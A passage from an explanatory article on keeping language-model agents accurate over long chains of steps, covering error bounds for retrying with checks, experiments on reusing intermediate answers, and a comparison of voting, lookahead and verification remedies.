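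Raising the limit from 12 to 20 tries brings the bound to about 0.980, and more tries cannot raise it above 0.9998¹⁰⁰ = 0.9802. With e = 0.01, the bound stays below 0.37 even with unlimited tries. To guarantee 95% over 100 steps, the check can let through at most about one wrong result per 1,950 acceptances. Over a million steps, it can let through at most about one in 20 million. Few checks on written text come close to that rate, but a program that checks the rules of a puzzle can.

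The bound assumes that each attempt starts over from the same state, so it doesn't cover a program that tells the model why its last attempt failed, as many people would in practice. It is also a worst case, because a later step may repair a wrong result.

### Experiments on reusing answers

Liu and colleagues also tested models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers to the first problem, a program selected some of them, and the model then tried the second problem with varying amounts of the first problem's solution in its prompt. On average, four DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved the second problem in 36.2% of pairs when the prompt included nothing from the first, 57.2% when it included the answer, and 58.3% when it included the reasoning and answer.

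These figures don't test the bound, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Each task had only two problems, with no check on the steps within them. A task counted as a success if any of several attempts solved the second problem, even if the first answer was wrong. When the selection found no good answer to the first problem, the program continued anyway, whereas the loop in the proof would have stopped.

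The two problems in each pair were also unrelated, so the answer to the first could not help solve the second. The 21-point gain must come from something else, perhaps the instructions, which differed between the prompts. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether reusing intermediate work helps. A proper test would use a long chain in which each step needs the previous step's result, and would count how often the check accepts an error.

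In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to hard steps, the models made 32 attempts at each of a set of sums and products. On three-digit addition in base 7, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 8% of problems right on its first attempt and 98% right on at least one of its 32 attempts. On base-7 products of seven or more digits, all 32 attempts failed on every problem. Retrying can produce a right answer that a model rarely gives, but checking and voting can't help if the model never gives one.

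### What each remedy takes for granted

| Remedy | Independent errors | A way to check steps | A known plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKER | The right answer must beat every wrong one at each step | Only length and format | In the prompt |
| LEAD | A wrong answer may be the most common at a step if rollouts from earlier steps get it right | Not needed | In the prompt |
| Retries with a check | Right answers may be rare, but each try must be a fresh draw | Must almost never pass a wrong result | Steps fixed in advance |

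If a good check exists, it takes fewer model calls than voting. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that without any feedback on correctness, the number of calls per step has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length, as it does in MAKER. A perfect check removes that growth. Their proof covers tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error, while LEAD depends on such signs.

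When checks are expensive, a program can run them every few steps and go back to the last good state if one fails. Checking less often costs less but wastes more work after an error. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval from the price of a check and the error rate. In tests on GPT-6 Astra, the interval they predicted was the best one at every price they tried.

The puzzles also make it unusually easy to pass work from one call to the next, because a list of disks or pieces describes the position completely. Anchan and Sen tested agents that had to summarise their work for the next one, splitting a ledger reconciliation task so that each agent handled five steps. They predicted that splitting would help beyond 10 steps, based on separate measurements of how accuracy fell with length and how much the summaries lost. Splitting did better than a single agent at all three lengths they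 tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps.

All of these methods are harder to apply to checking a report than to solving a puzzle. A program usually can't check a verdict to decide whether to retry, and looking ahead doesn't help because checking the next sentence doesn't depend on the verdict for the current one. That leaves voting, but an ambiguous sentence is likely to cause the same error in every vote.
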